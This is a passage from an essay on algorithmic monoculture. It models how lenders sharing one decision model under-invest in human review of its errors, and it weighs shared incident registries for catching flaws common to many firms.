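People who suspect a mistake often try another organisation, which limits the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a wrongly refused borrower loses $40 in time and trouble if the next lender approves the loan, but $200 if that lender refuses too. If the two lenders make independent mistakes and each wrongly refuses 1% of good borrowers, a wrong refusal costs the borrower about $42 on average. If they share a model and its mistakes, it costs $200. The loss L in the per-case review rule therefore depends partly on which models other organisations use. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion from a hospital with the same diagnostic software can get the same wrong diagnosis again.

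Firms also lose a source of information about their own mistakes. A lender with its own model can learn from rivals who make money on the people it refused. If every lender refuses the same people, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the best objection to monoculture. Comparing approval rates with competitors doesn't reveal a flaw in the shared model either, because the flaw changes everyone's rate at once.

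A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. But it would bear all the losses, while every other user of the model could benefit from the results.

Flaws may be easier to find in a shared model. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm than on a complicated interaction between many. If a hundred firms use the same model, their reviewers are all testing the same program and could find a flaw very quickly if they shared their results.

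### Why each firm reviews too little

Suppose 100 firms like the one in the running example use the same model, and a flaw affects them all at once. They pool their findings, and everyone stops using the model after reviewers anywhere have caught five errors. If the firms review R cases a year in total, each firm makes kV/(dR) wrong decisions before that happens. For N firms, the average yearly cost of reviews and flaws is

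cR + λNkVL/(dR),

which is lowest when R = √(λNkVL/(cd)). With 100 firms, this is about 45,600 reviews a year, or 456 per firm.

A firm that counts only its own losses leaves N out of the calculation, so it stops adding reviews once the total reaches 4,560, the number one firm would choose on its own. The total is too low by a factor of √N, which here is 10.

| | Reviews per firm | Wrong decisions before recognition, all firms | Average yearly cost, all firms |
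|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its findings to itself | 4,560 | 137,000 | $2.74 million |
| Firms share findings but count only their own losses | 46 | 137,000 | $1.38 million |
| Firms share findings and minimise the total cost | 456 | 13,700 | $0.27 million |

Sharing findings halves the cost even if each firm acts only in its own interest, but only because the firms do fewer reviews. The flaw still goes undetected for five days. If the firms agreed to do 456 reviews each, they would catch it in half a day.

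If the firms differ in size, the largest has the most to lose, so in the calculation it does all the reviewing and the others rely on it. A vendor could solve the problem by requiring a minimum number of reviews in its contracts, or by doing the reviews itself. It would have a good reason to do enough reviews if it had to compensate its customers for their losses.

### What could shared incident reports repair?

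Firms that don't trust each other with their review records could still report failures to a common registry. This would help most when each firm has seen only one or two errors and dismissed them as ordinary mistakes. If five firms each report one swapped date, together they have enough evidence to suspect the program, as long as they record the cause of the error and the version of the model.

A registry that delivers reports slowly could do harm if firms relied on it. In the example, each day of delay costs the 100 firms an average of $274,000 a year. If firms cut their own reviews to 456 each and the shared warnings took more than nine days to reach them, they would have done better to do 4,560 reviews each and not share their findings.

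Existing registries are not designed to help operators find shared flaws. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of AI agents, with a source and a quotation for each. It excludes non-generative classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, so Michigan's fraud system would probably not qualify. It also merges several reports of one event into a single record. That is sensible for a catalogue, but an operator looking for a shared flaw needs to know how many firms have reported it and how many decisions it affected.

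The registry's cases, like the four failures described earlier, cannot show how often such failures occur, as Kumar and colleagues warn. The mix of cases also depends on who reports them. Of the cases in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, but the figure rises to 40% without the ten sources that contributed the most cases. To estimate a rate, firms would have to report how many randomly chosen decisions they checked and how many errors they found.

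No reporting scheme can pass on errors that nobody has noticed. If a hundred lenders refuse a borrower who would have repaid, none of them has a loss to report, and each will record its refusal as a sound decision.
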